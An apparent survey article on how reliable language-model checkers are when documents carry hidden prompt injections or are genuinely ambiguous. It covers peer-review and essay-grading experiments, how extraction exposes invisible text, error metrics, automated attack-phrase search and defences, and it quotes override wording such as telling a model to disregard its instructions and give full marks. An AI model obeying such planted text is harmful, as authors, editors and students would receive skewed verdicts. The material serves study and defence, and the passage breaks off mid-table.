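# Reliability of language-model checkers on adversarial and ambiguous documents

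## What a language-model checker does and how its errors are counted

A language-model checker is a large language model that receives a document and written criteria and returns a verdict. The document may be a manuscript, a student essay, a report or a court filing. The verdict may be pass or fail, accept or reject, a score or a label. Researchers mostly call such a system an LLM judge, though some call it a grader or a reviewer. Much of their work is on checkers that grade other language models' answers, so applying the findings to documents requires some care.

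A language-model checker's verdicts become unreliable when someone puts text into the document to sway the checker. They are also unreliable when careful people applying the same criteria would reach different verdicts on the document.

### From file to verdict

Suppose an author submits a twelve-page manuscript as a PDF, and the journal wants to know whether the conclusions follow from the reported results. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of attacks on such systems and of their uses in security, write the operation as a function:

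R = P(X, C)

X is the material under review, here one manuscript. C is the context, which consists of the instructions, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. P is the language model's evaluation, and R is its written reply. If X contains two items, the model compares them, and if it contains more, the model ranks them, but a document checker usually handles one at a time.

Software must convert a file before the model can process it. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a page of developer documentation, describes a system that converts each page to an image, extracts its text, and supplies both to the model. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for PDFs. However, OpenAI's software extracts only text from Word files, leaving out embedded images and charts, and takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet. A checker could therefore fail a Word manuscript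 for lacking a figure that human readers can see.

Software then combines the extracted text and the instructions into a prompt. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a paper on aggregating scores from language-model judges, uses direct-scoring prompts with typical parts: the evaluator's role and the criterion, any source material, the text to score, sometimes a reference answer, and the required output format. The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

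Finally, software extracts the verdict from the reply, and verdicts can be lost at this step. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot in which judges gave their verdicts in free text, and no verdict could be extracted from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. The model had repeated itself until it hit the length limit, before reaching a verdict. Ayyagari had set its reasoning budget to the minimum, which probably caused the fault, and the failures almost disappeared once the interface forced replies into fixed fields. A checker's developer still has to decide whether to count an unreadable reply as a pass, count it as a fail, or ask again, and that choice alone can change the error rates.

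### Why a document can act as an instruction

In the formula above, the manuscript and the criteria are separate arguments. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) has an earlier definition that is closer to what happens inside the model. It uses an operator, ⊕, to combine the input and its context into one text, where the input may be at the beginning, middle or end.

A language model works only on a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that all language models continue such a sequence, whether or not they were trained for chat. A chat interface sends messages with labelled roles, such as "user" and "assistant", but a template then converts the whole list into a single string, as Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains. The role labels become markers inside that string. Training can teach a model to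 respect these markers, but does not guarantee that it will.

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, exploits this through text in the material under review that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's checker that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, which the model may follow.

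The title compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent that attack because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a properly built query always keeps the two separate. David C argues that language models have no such separation, since inside them "there is only ever 'next token'", and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

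That conclusion applies to current designs. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) also treats the missing separation between instructions and data as the root cause, and it changes the model to address it. The design rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word is represented differently as an instruction and as data. Models trained this way resisted standard injection tests better, even without special safety training. A journal that rents a model over the internet cannot make such a change. It can mark off the document with delimiters and add warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers useful but not a hard security boundary.

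### Why software reads text that a person cannot see

Many injections are hidden instructions, text that addresses the checker and that a human reader does not see. A visible injection would embarrass its author as soon as an editor opened the file. Hiding the text is possible because displaying a document and extracting its text are different operations. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting such text, notes that there are many ways to conceal words on the page while keeping them in the exported text. The checker works from the extracted text, since the parser determines what enters the prompt (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026).

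In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) explain that the PDF format deliberately has one path for drawing characters and another for recovering them as text for search, copying and accessibility. The standard does not require the two to agree. Liu and Ming found 25 kinds of mismatch and tested them in March 2026 on seven commercial services, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25, and the most vulnerable service was vulnerable to 21. In 1,260 control runs with the mismatch removed, no model produced the planted content.

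The text planted in those tests consisted of harmless claims and altered answers, so the results show that unseen text reaches the model and appears in its output, but not how often a model would obey an unseen command. Some of the mismatches don't involve hidden text. The page is fully visible, but the extractor returns different words, or the same words in another order, so a filter that looks for hidden text won't detect them. Reading the page as an image should help, and in one web product it did for short files, but the planted text reappeared in longer ones.

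### Adversarial text and ambiguous cases

Adversarial text is written to get a particular verdict from the checker. Hidden instructions are the crudest form, but a visible passage that flatters or misleads the checker without instructing it can serve the same purpose. The experimenter usually has the document both with and without the added text, and can compare the checker's verdicts on the two. An addition that doesn't improve the document's merits shouldn't change the verdict.

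An ambiguous case has no such author. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace it to unclear items, unclear criteria, or principled disagreement among the people rating. Raters may differ over whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, for instance, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture in which someone makes it. The usual practice is to collect several human ratings, boil them down to one "gold" label and score the checker against that. Where two verdicts are defensible, this procedure books one of them as an error. (Some studies avoid the problem by asking raters for every option they find reasonable, their response set.)

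Measuring a checker's reliability on adversarial documents therefore requires different evidence from measuring it on ambiguous ones. A test on adversarial text can work without a correct verdict for each document, because it compares the checker's verdicts with each other. An ambiguous document may have no single correct verdict, so an error rate means little until someone decides which verdicts to allow.

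### False passes, false fails and the trouble with accuracy

When the correct verdicts are known, two rates measure a checker's errors. The false-pass rate is the share of flawed documents that the checker passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of sound documents that it fails.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, mixes the two in proportions that depend on the test set. If a share *f* of the documents is flawed,

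accuracy = *f* × (1 − false pass rate) + (1 − *f*) × (1 − false fail rate)

A checker that fails every document without reading it has a false pass rate of 0 and a false fail rate of 100%, so its accuracy equals *f*, the share of documents that are flawed. If 90% of the documents are flawed, it is 90% accurate.

Test sets like that are common because the easiest way to build one is to plant defects. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a real case close to the extreme in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check security reports against a list of yes/no questions that another model had drafted, and a single "no" failed the report. The checker caught 98.6% of the flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. They calculated that it would still be more accurate than a workable hand-written list whenever more than 80% of the reports were flawed.

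When flaws are rare, a checker can also score higher on accuracy while missing more of them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge B was more accurate overall but missed 36 violations, while Judge A missed 20.

| Checker | False pass rate | False fail rate | Flawed share of test set | Accuracy on that set | Accuracy on an evenly split set |
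|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails everything | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Model-drafted checklist (Asgari and colleagues) | 1.4% | 94.4% | 90% | 89% | 52% |
| Judge A (Collot and colleagues) | 24% | 15% | 8.3% | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B (Collot and colleagues) | 43% | 8% | 8.3% | 90% | 75% |

The last column is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed documents caught and the share of sound ones passed. Collot and colleagues recommend it as the single figure for choosing a judge, because two numbers often don't settle which of two judges is better. This is reasonable for comparing how often different systems break a rule. But when a checker reviews documents, the two errors are rarely equally serious, and a journal may well prefer twenty unnecessary second looks to publishing one fabricated result. Balanced accuracy weights both rates equally, whereas reporting them separately,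 as Asgari and colleagues do, lets readers choose their own weighting.

A checker's errors also distort its pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a checker that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If half the answers are good, it will pass 60% of all answers (0.9 × 50% plus 0.3 × 50%). Its pass rate overstates the share of good answers when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this, unless the checker passes every answer, because its pass rate is then 100% regardless of how many are good.

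### Attack success, changed verdicts and the clean repeat

Studies of adversarial text mostly report one of two further figures. The first, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the added text produces the verdict its author wanted. General work on prompt injection defines success a little differently. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), an attack succeeds when the model responds to the injected instruction instead of treating it as data. For a checker, the verdict is what matters, but counting verdicts can make an attack look more effective than it is. If a checker already passes 60% of clean manuscripts, an attack that aims for a pass but has no effect will still be counted as successful about 60% of the time. The attack success rate is therefore informative only when it is reported with the clean pass rate or measured on documents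 that fail when clean.

The verdict change rate is the share of documents whose verdict differs between two conditions, such as with and without a hidden instruction. It avoids that complication, but it also includes changes that occur between identical runs. This run-to-run variation persists even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable token. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests, but has not isolated the cause.

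Ayyagari measures the variation by running the same item several times and calculating the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If an item passes nine of ten runs, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so its flip rate is 20%. Across four judges that chose between two answers, the flip rate averaged over items ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), so a baseline from one model is no use for another.

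It can also be much higher. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed. Near-ties were the least stable. On a rerun, 43.4% of exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of the clearest outcomes. Pass-or-fail verdicts on single documents may be more stable than this. Still, in a small check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one language model repeated 82 rubric judgements and gave the same answer on 71.

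A raw change rate can thus mislead badly. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default, which looks like a large effect until one sets it beside the 21.2% that changed with no new instruction at all. Yorke subtracts the average variation of the two setups:

excess = change between setups − ½ (change on repeating the first + change on repeating the second)

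This leaves 6.7 points. The same calculation works for a test of hidden instructions, with the clean documents as the first condition and the altered ones as the second. Such a test needs at least a repeat of the clean run. Repeating the altered run is also useful, because an instruction that pushes every document to a pass would make the verdicts unusually consistent between runs. In Yorke's experiment, a judge that returned only a label changed 5.6% of its outcomes on a rerun. Its difference from the default, beyond rerun variation, was 28.2 points when calculated with both repeats and 20.5 with only the default's repeat.

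The direction of the changes also helps distinguish an attack from random variation. An attack written to win a pass should move verdicts mostly one way. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between Yorke's first two identical runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, roughly what chance would produce.

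## Experiments with plain hidden instructions in papers and essays

A plain hidden instruction is a sentence or paragraph of ordinary language that calls for a favourable verdict. Four research teams published controlled tests of these instructions between January and June 2026, and their main results look hard to reconcile. In one experiment, acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100%, while in another, grades from leading models rose by 2.6 percentage points.

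Most of the gap comes from the teams' choice of models. Wording, placement and the choice of documents explain some of the rest. Two of the designs cannot fully separate the effect of the hidden text from ordinary variation between runs, though their data put some limits on it.

### Four designs

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, prepared four versions of a single urology paper, one without flaws and three with flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. Their hidden text, in white letters on a white page, praised the article and recommended accepting it without revision. The reviewers were Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all small models by 2026 standards. The team repeated every condition 30 times.

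In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested 90 recent preprints and 90 published articles in critical care and cardiology, with a single reading of each. They converted the manuscripts to Word files and removed anything that showed which had been published in a journal. In July and August 2025, they uploaded the files by hand to the chat services of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. After a model recommended acceptance or rejection, they inserted white text asking for the opposite between the abstract and the introduction, then uploaded the file again.

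In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2026) tested grading instead of peer review. Models marked 72 student papers and 72 longer professional research papers out of ten on five criteria. Each paper had a clean version and six altered ones, with a short or long injection at the beginning, middle or end, and each model graded every version ten times. The team tested three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 (at two reasoning settings), with GPT-4o mini as a weaker comparison. They report roughly 40,000 gradings, which is the total for the four frontier configurations alone.

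*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range of models. Each of its twelve models reviewed 898 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, once with a hidden instruction to review the paper positively and once without. Instead of using white text, the team hid the instruction with a font that made it look like something harmless on the page, such as a copyright notice, while software still extracted the instruction.

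| Study | Documents | Models | Readings per document and condition | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 paper in 4 versions | 3 small | 30 | Acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100% |
| Tomazini and colleagues | 180 manuscripts | 4 in chat services | 1 | 84.4% of recommendations changed (608 of 720) |
| Wanjura and colleagues | 144 papers | 3 frontier, 1 small | 10 | Grades rose 2.6 points on frontier models, nearly 20 on the small one |
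| Li and colleagues | 898 papers | 12 | 1 | Scores rose on 7% to 100% of the papers first scored below 8, depending on model and conference |

### Small and older models

Three of the four studies tested GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, and it was easy to sway in all three. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the mean score it gave rose from 3.14 to 4.85 on a five-point scale. Wanjura and colleagues measured a rise of nearly 20 percentage points, or almost two marks out of ten.

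Li and colleagues looked only at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the hidden instruction. With the instruction added, GPT-4o mini raised its score on 96.4% of such papers from NeurIPS 2022 and 91.9% from ICLR 2023, but on only 25.8% from ICLR 2025. The instruction and its position were the same throughout, and the two ICLR prompts used the same rating scale. The team does not explain the drop. Testing on the 2025 papers alone would have made the model seem fairly safe.

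The other two models in the urology experiment were no more resistant to the hidden text. Gemini 2.0 Flash's mean score rose from 2.50 to 5.00, with a perfect score on every run. Claude 3 Haiku's mean rose only from 4.00 to 4.99, but its recommendations changed completely. Under a neutral prompt, none of the three models recommended accepting a clean manuscript, but nearly every review recommended acceptance when the hidden text was present. A stricter prompt did not stop the manipulation.

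Choi and colleagues also checked whether the reviews still found the planted flaws. Even without hidden text, only 18.9% of reviews found all of them, and with it the share fell to 8.5%. Almost all of this decline came from the version with flawed methods, where the share fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. In the versions with flawed results or discussion, it was below 0.5% with or without hidden text. The share of reviews that found at least one flaw dropped significantly only in the version with flawed results, from 74.4% to 62.2%. Some reviews named a flaw and still recommended acceptance.

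*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a similar effect in school essays. A forcefully worded instruction placed in the essay text raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The grading prompt was simple and had no protection against injection, so the result is a baseline for an unprotected system.

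### How far the designs support the numbers

Thirty reviews of one manuscript are much weaker evidence than reviews of thirty manuscripts. Claude 3 Haiku gave the clean urology paper a 4 on every run, so the later runs added almost no information. A standard formula in survey statistics expresses the loss. If each of *n* documents has *m* readings, and readings of the same document correlate at *ρ*, the data are worth about

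*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent readings. With a correlation of 0.9, 120 readings of the four urology manuscripts are worth between four and five. At the same correlation, the 1,440 readings behind each average in the Wharton study are worth about 158, because they cover 144 papers. The very small P values that Choi and colleagues report thus establish that hidden text swayed these models on this paper, and leave open how large the effect would be on others. The team itself names the single specialty as a limitation.

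Tomazini and colleagues tested a respectable sample of 180 manuscripts, but they ran each condition only once and never repeated the clean run. This omission matters more than usual because the inserted text always opposed the first verdict, so every chance change in the verdict matched the inserted instruction.

The clean acceptance rates nevertheless limit how much chance could have contributed. If a model accepts a given manuscript with probability *p* on each review, two clean runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a given overall acceptance rate, the average of this probability across manuscripts is highest when every manuscript has the same *p*, which then equals the overall rate. The last column below gives this maximum.

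| Model | Accepted when clean | Changed after hidden text | Most that a clean repeat would be expected to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.3% | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7% | 97.8% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 82.8% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.2% | 57.2% | 29% |

Even for Claude Opus 4, the hidden text should therefore account for at least 28 of the 57 points, and for DeepSeek-V3 it accounts for nearly all of the difference. This calculation assumes the two runs differed only in the inserted text, but different operators handled the clean and the altered manuscripts. Tomazini and colleagues acknowledge that an operator's phrasing or reading of the replies could have introduced some bias.

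The headline figure is also weak evidence about hidden requests for acceptance, the attack that editors worry about. Because the models initially accepted most manuscripts, 643 of the 720 insertions asked for rejection, and 550 of those worked. Only 77 asked for acceptance, and 58 of those worked. Chance is also harder to rule out for manuscripts that a model initially rejected. In the worst case, a repeat without the hidden instruction would accept them at the model's overall acceptance rate, which is 82% for Claude Opus 4. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4 accepted 15 of 32, or 47%, so these figures alone can't rule out that chance explains the whole shift. Variation that large is unlikely, since only 3 of the same 32 verdicts changed when the prompt included a warning, but the experiment lacked the clean repeat needed to confirm this.

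Claude Opus 4 detected the inserted text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them, citing ethical violations. The analysis sorts all 180 outcomes into acceptances and rejections, so some of the 103 changed recommendations may be refusals.

Li and colleagues did not report a repeat of the clean run either. They ran each model once per condition, at temperature zero, and acknowledge that results may still vary slightly. Their main measure counts only score increases among papers that scored below 8 on the clean run, so it includes chance increases but not chance decreases. A paper that scored unusually low on the clean run is also likely to score higher on the second run, even if the hidden instruction has no effect.

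A side experiment gives a rough limit on how much of the increase could come from ordinary variation. The team tried five wordings of the instruction on Gemini 3 Flash, using ICLR 2023 papers. The share of papers that rose to a score of 8 or more was 31.6% with the weakest wording and 67.1% with the standard one. Unless the weakest wording itself lowered scores, ordinary variation accounts for at most 31.6%, and the standard instruction for at least 35 percentage points.

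Li and colleagues describe their threshold of 8 as acceptance level, but the rating scales in their prompts label an 8 "Strong Accept". A 6 already meant acceptance on the ICLR scale, as did a 7 on the NeurIPS scale, so some of the papers that the instruction "promoted" had passed without it. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 99% of the papers below 8, whereas Llama-3.3-70B scored about 3% of the ICLR 2023 papers below 8. The instruction's 100% success rate with Llama at that conference therefore rests on roughly ten papers.

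The evidence that hidden instructions soften written criticism is even weaker. With the instructions added, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer weaknesses for about 39% of papers, although its scores hardly changed. But the prompt asked for three to five weaknesses, and a model choosing at random among those three numbers would list fewer in its second review than in its first a third of the time.

### Newer models

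The twelve models in Li and colleagues' study include several generations from the same developers. The table shows the share of papers first scored below 8 whose score rose. It uses the figures for each conference because the team's overall figure for Gemini 3 Flash, 76%, is higher than all three conference figures it should summarise.

| Model and date | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
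| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 55.0% | 59.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
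| Qwen3.5-9B (March 2026) | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |

OpenAI's models became much harder to sway over these twenty months. Google's Flash models did not improve between June 2025 and May 2026, so a newer model is not necessarily harder to sway. Because the percentages include chance increases, the real effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be close to zero.

A model's size is also a poor guide to how well it resists hidden instructions. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small and resisted well. Wanjura and colleagues advise caution with smaller models, but the only small model they tested was GPT-4o mini, which was already old. Resistance seems to depend on whether the developer trained the model against this kind of text, though none of the four studies could test that directly.

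The frontier models tested at Wharton fit the same pattern, with one exception. Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no effect in nearly every condition, and GPT-5.2 showed small effects at both reasoning settings. But long injections at the beginning or in the middle of the longer professional papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's grades by more than 10 percentage points. The pooled average of 2.6 points understates the risk for a university that uses Gemini 3 Pro to grade such papers.

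Claude models were among the least affected in three studies that used different documents and measures, and Gemini models were among the most affected. But Claude 3 Haiku followed the hidden text almost every time in the urology experiment, so a developer's name is not a safe basis for choosing a checker.

### Wording and placement

Longer injections worked better in the Wharton experiments. The short version was one sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions and give full marks. The long version was a paragraph saying that it overrode all earlier instructions and that the model must give top marks on each criterion. The long version had more than twice the effect of the short one on frontier models, where both effects were small, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

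The side experiment on Gemini 3 Flash shows that an instruction's wording matters as well as its length. An instruction that named the top score raised the score of every paper, while one that asked the model to leave out negative points raised it for 36.7%. An instruction to be positive raised scores for 84.8% of papers on its own and for 73.4% when it began by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The percentages correspond to 79 papers, so the gap between 84.8% and 73.4% is nine papers on single runs and could be chance, but the gap between 36.7% and 100% is too large for that.

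The text in the urology experiment contained no command, so a filter that searches documents for commands would not have caught it. It read like a reviewer's own recommendation, and the models adopted it.

Repeating an instruction had little effect. With one to nine copies, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score on between 46.8% and 58.2% of papers, with no clear trend. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, also found that repetition had minimal impact, and that ratings depended more on where the instruction was placed.

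Studies differ on where a hidden instruction is most effective. On Gemini 3 Flash, an instruction at the bottom of the paper raised the score in 91.1% of cases, compared with 73.4% at the top and 58.2% in the middle. On Gemini 3 Pro, however, Wanjura and colleagues found that text at the end had little or no effect. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to text at the end, while position made little difference for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two Gemini experiments used different wording, documents and review prompts as well as different models, so the reason for their opposite results is unclear. Tests of a checker therefore need to try the instruction in more than one position.

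A hidden instruction can also fail because the checker never receives it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, the researchers put tiny white text after the conclusion of rejected papers. One of the systems they tested, LLM-Review, has an input limit that usually cuts off the conclusion and the hidden text after it, so they had to add the text directly to the system's input to test it fairly. If they hadn't noticed the cutoff, they might have mistaken it for resistance to the instruction. Hidden text on the first page would still reach the system.

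### The route into the model and the choice of documents

Tomazini and colleagues used chat services because individual reviewers are likely to do the same. Their prompt asked only for an evaluation and a recommendation to accept or reject. Li and colleagues called the models from a program, with detailed criteria, a rating scale and a fixed output format, and the Wharton team supplied a scoring rubric. Using a chat service may well affect the result, because the service adds its own instructions and converts the file in ways the user cannot inspect. But none of the four teams ran the same model both through a chat service and from a program, and the high change rates in the chat experiment could equally come from its older models or its bare prompt. However, detailed criteria did not protect the Gemini Flash models from hidden instructions.

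The studies' results look further apart than they are because the studies use different kinds of verdict. A mark out of ten can move slightly, whereas a recommendation to accept or reject either changes or does not. An average can also hide large changes in a few documents. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, a hidden instruction raised the mean rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21, but a two-point rise on one paper in six would produce nearly the same average.

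Documents also differ in how much their results can improve. Choi and colleagues started from an acceptance rate of zero, which left the most room to show an effect. The Wharton team deliberately anchored its marks towards the middle of the scale to leave room for an increase. In the chat experiment, the results for most manuscripts could only stay the same or get worse.

Choosing rejected papers does not necessarily solve this. *Beyond Imitation* used papers that ICLR had rejected, but their clean scores were already above the borderline for acceptance. The study suggests that the authors had improved these papers after review and before posting them publicly. Rejected papers from a public archive may therefore be better than the versions the reviewers rejected, in which case a test on them will understate how much hidden text can raise a bad manuscript's score.

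*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this literature, concludes that an AI reviewer that is robust in one setting may be vulnerable with another model, prompt or evaluation pipeline. The ICLR results for GPT-4o mini show that robustness can vary even for a single model. A published resistance rate is a reason to shortlist a model, but whoever deploys the checker still has to test it with the actual prompt, file conversion and type of document.

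### Resisting an instruction without reporting it

In the Wharton experiments, frontier models rarely mentioned hidden instructions, even when they ignored them. They did so in only 1.4% of trials on average. Claude Opus 4.5's grades barely moved, but it mentioned an injection in only 0.1% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 without reasoning each did so in between 2.6% and 2.8% of trials, which implies a rate near zero for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. GPT-4o mini never mentioned an injection.

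The models mentioned 4.1% of the injections in the middle of a paper and 0.1% of those at the beginning or end, perhaps because an order to award full marks stands out more in the middle of an argument. They mentioned 2.3% of the short injections and 0.6% of the long ones. The long text ended by telling the model not to mention it, and the models may sometimes have followed that instruction while refusing other parts of the injection.

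A model can also report a hidden instruction and still be swayed by it. When Tomazini and colleagues asked models to look for planted recommendations, DeepSeek-V3 pointed them out in 61.1% of manuscripts but still changed 99.4% of its verdicts. A report of hidden text is therefore no evidence that the verdict is sound, and a document may contain hidden text even if the model reports none.

A model that resists a hidden instruction without mentioning it may be good enough for a teacher who only wants a fair mark. A journal editor would also want to know about the attempt, because trying to manipulate a review is itself misconduct. Wanjura and colleagues recommend that a second model examine the grading transcripts when the stakes are high. The second model can catch a mention of the instruction buried in a long reply, but it has much less evidence to find if the first model said nothing about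 it.

### Figures for the newest models

The latest model in any of the four studies dates from May 2026. For newer models, the main public evidence is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a release. These include tests of indirect injections, which are instructions placed in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as a hidden instruction in a manuscript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates similar to Sol's for two other GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

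OpenAI generated those attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used automated attacks of this kind to train the model, so the test may resemble the training. An outside company, Gray Swan, ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks and up to 15 attempts at each scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's measure better reflects the situation of an author who can try several versions of a hidden text on a public model before submitting the paper.

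Neither test involved grading a document. In Gray Swan's scenarios the model was an agent writing code or operating a computer, and the injected text was meant to make it steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise treats prompt injection as a matter of "agentic safety", alongside the misuse of coding and computer-use agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's November card, also lists the topic under agentic systems.

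An inflated grade looks much less alarming than a stolen password, so a model that has learned to be suspicious of instructions to send money might still be swayed by a favourable opinion in the middle of a manuscript, particularly one phrased as a recommendation, as in the urology experiment. But GPT-5.4 already resisted a plain instruction in most papers, and GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to do worse. The agent tests make strong resistance in grading likely, but they did not include grading.

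## Attack texts found by automated search or by training against the checker

An attacker who writes a hidden instruction by hand has to guess what will sway the checker. An automated search uses trial and error instead. Software generates many candidate texts, a checker scores documents containing them, and the software varies the texts that raised the scores most to make the next batch. An attacker who cannot query the real checker can run the search against another model, but the resulting text may not work on the real one.

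Training a language model with a checker's verdicts as its reward is also a form of search. The developer wants better answers, but training reinforces any answer the checker passes, including those it passes by mistake.

### Phrases that raise the score of any text

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for universal attack phrases, short strings that raise the score of whatever text they follow. They ran the search on FlanT5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, using only 40 summaries and 24 dialogue replies. They then tested the phrases on new texts with three larger models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases could make all three models return the maximum score regardless of the text, and a five-token phrase was enough to raise scores by a large amount.

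The attack phrases were much less effective when a model compared two texts than when it scored one. Document checkers usually score one document at a time, which is the more vulnerable setup. Raina and colleagues had some success detecting the phrases by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

### Searched attacks against hand-written ones

In the largest comparison, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), fixed attacks worked better than attacks found by search, although search should in principle do better. Li, Xu and colleagues built a test framework called RobustJudge with eight fixed attacks, seven search methods and eight defences, and applied it to 13 models. The models judged deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, including translation, summarisation, coding and mathematics.

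On translation, the most effective attack against all four judges was a hand-written combination of known injection techniques. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when a judge scored one answer and 51.1% when the judge compared the poor answer with a good reference. Word-by-word search methods, like that of Raina and colleagues, transferred poorly. Once scores were corrected for changes in text quality, these methods lowered them on average for all four judges. Every search had a fixed budget, so a longer search might do better.

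Both success rates are easy to misread. In the scoring test, an attack succeeds if the change in score exceeds the change in the text's quality, as measured by an automatic metric. A rise of one point out of ten can therefore count as a success, as can an unchanged score on a text that the attack made worse. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, but their average effect was only about 1.2 points out of ten. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, was more vulnerable. The average effect on it was 2.6 points, and one of the fixed attacks had an effect of 8.6 points.

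The comparison test counts how often the judge failed to choose the reference, whether or not the attack caused the failure. A judge choosing at random would fail half the time. Judges failed on 69.6% of text summaries but on only 28% to 31% of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions, and these differences may also reflect failures that the attack did not cause. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that summaries are harder to protect because their criteria are partly subjective. Most criteria for reviewing a manuscript are also partly subjective.

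The team also tested a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud, using a single flawed answer. The standard attacks barely changed its scores, and a search guided by those scores produced no stable increase. But adding irrelevant text to the answer made the scores swing widely. On one version of the service, the overall score was about 1 out of 10 with some lengths of added text and about 8 with another, although the flawed answer never changed. One example can't show how common this is, but the result is a reason to test a checker on padded documents.

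### What the defences and the prompt changed

RobustJudge's defences either blocked many sound answers or did little against the attacks. The table gives the results for translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence.

| Defence | Attack success rate with the defence | Effect on clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | Only 30% of normal scoring preserved |
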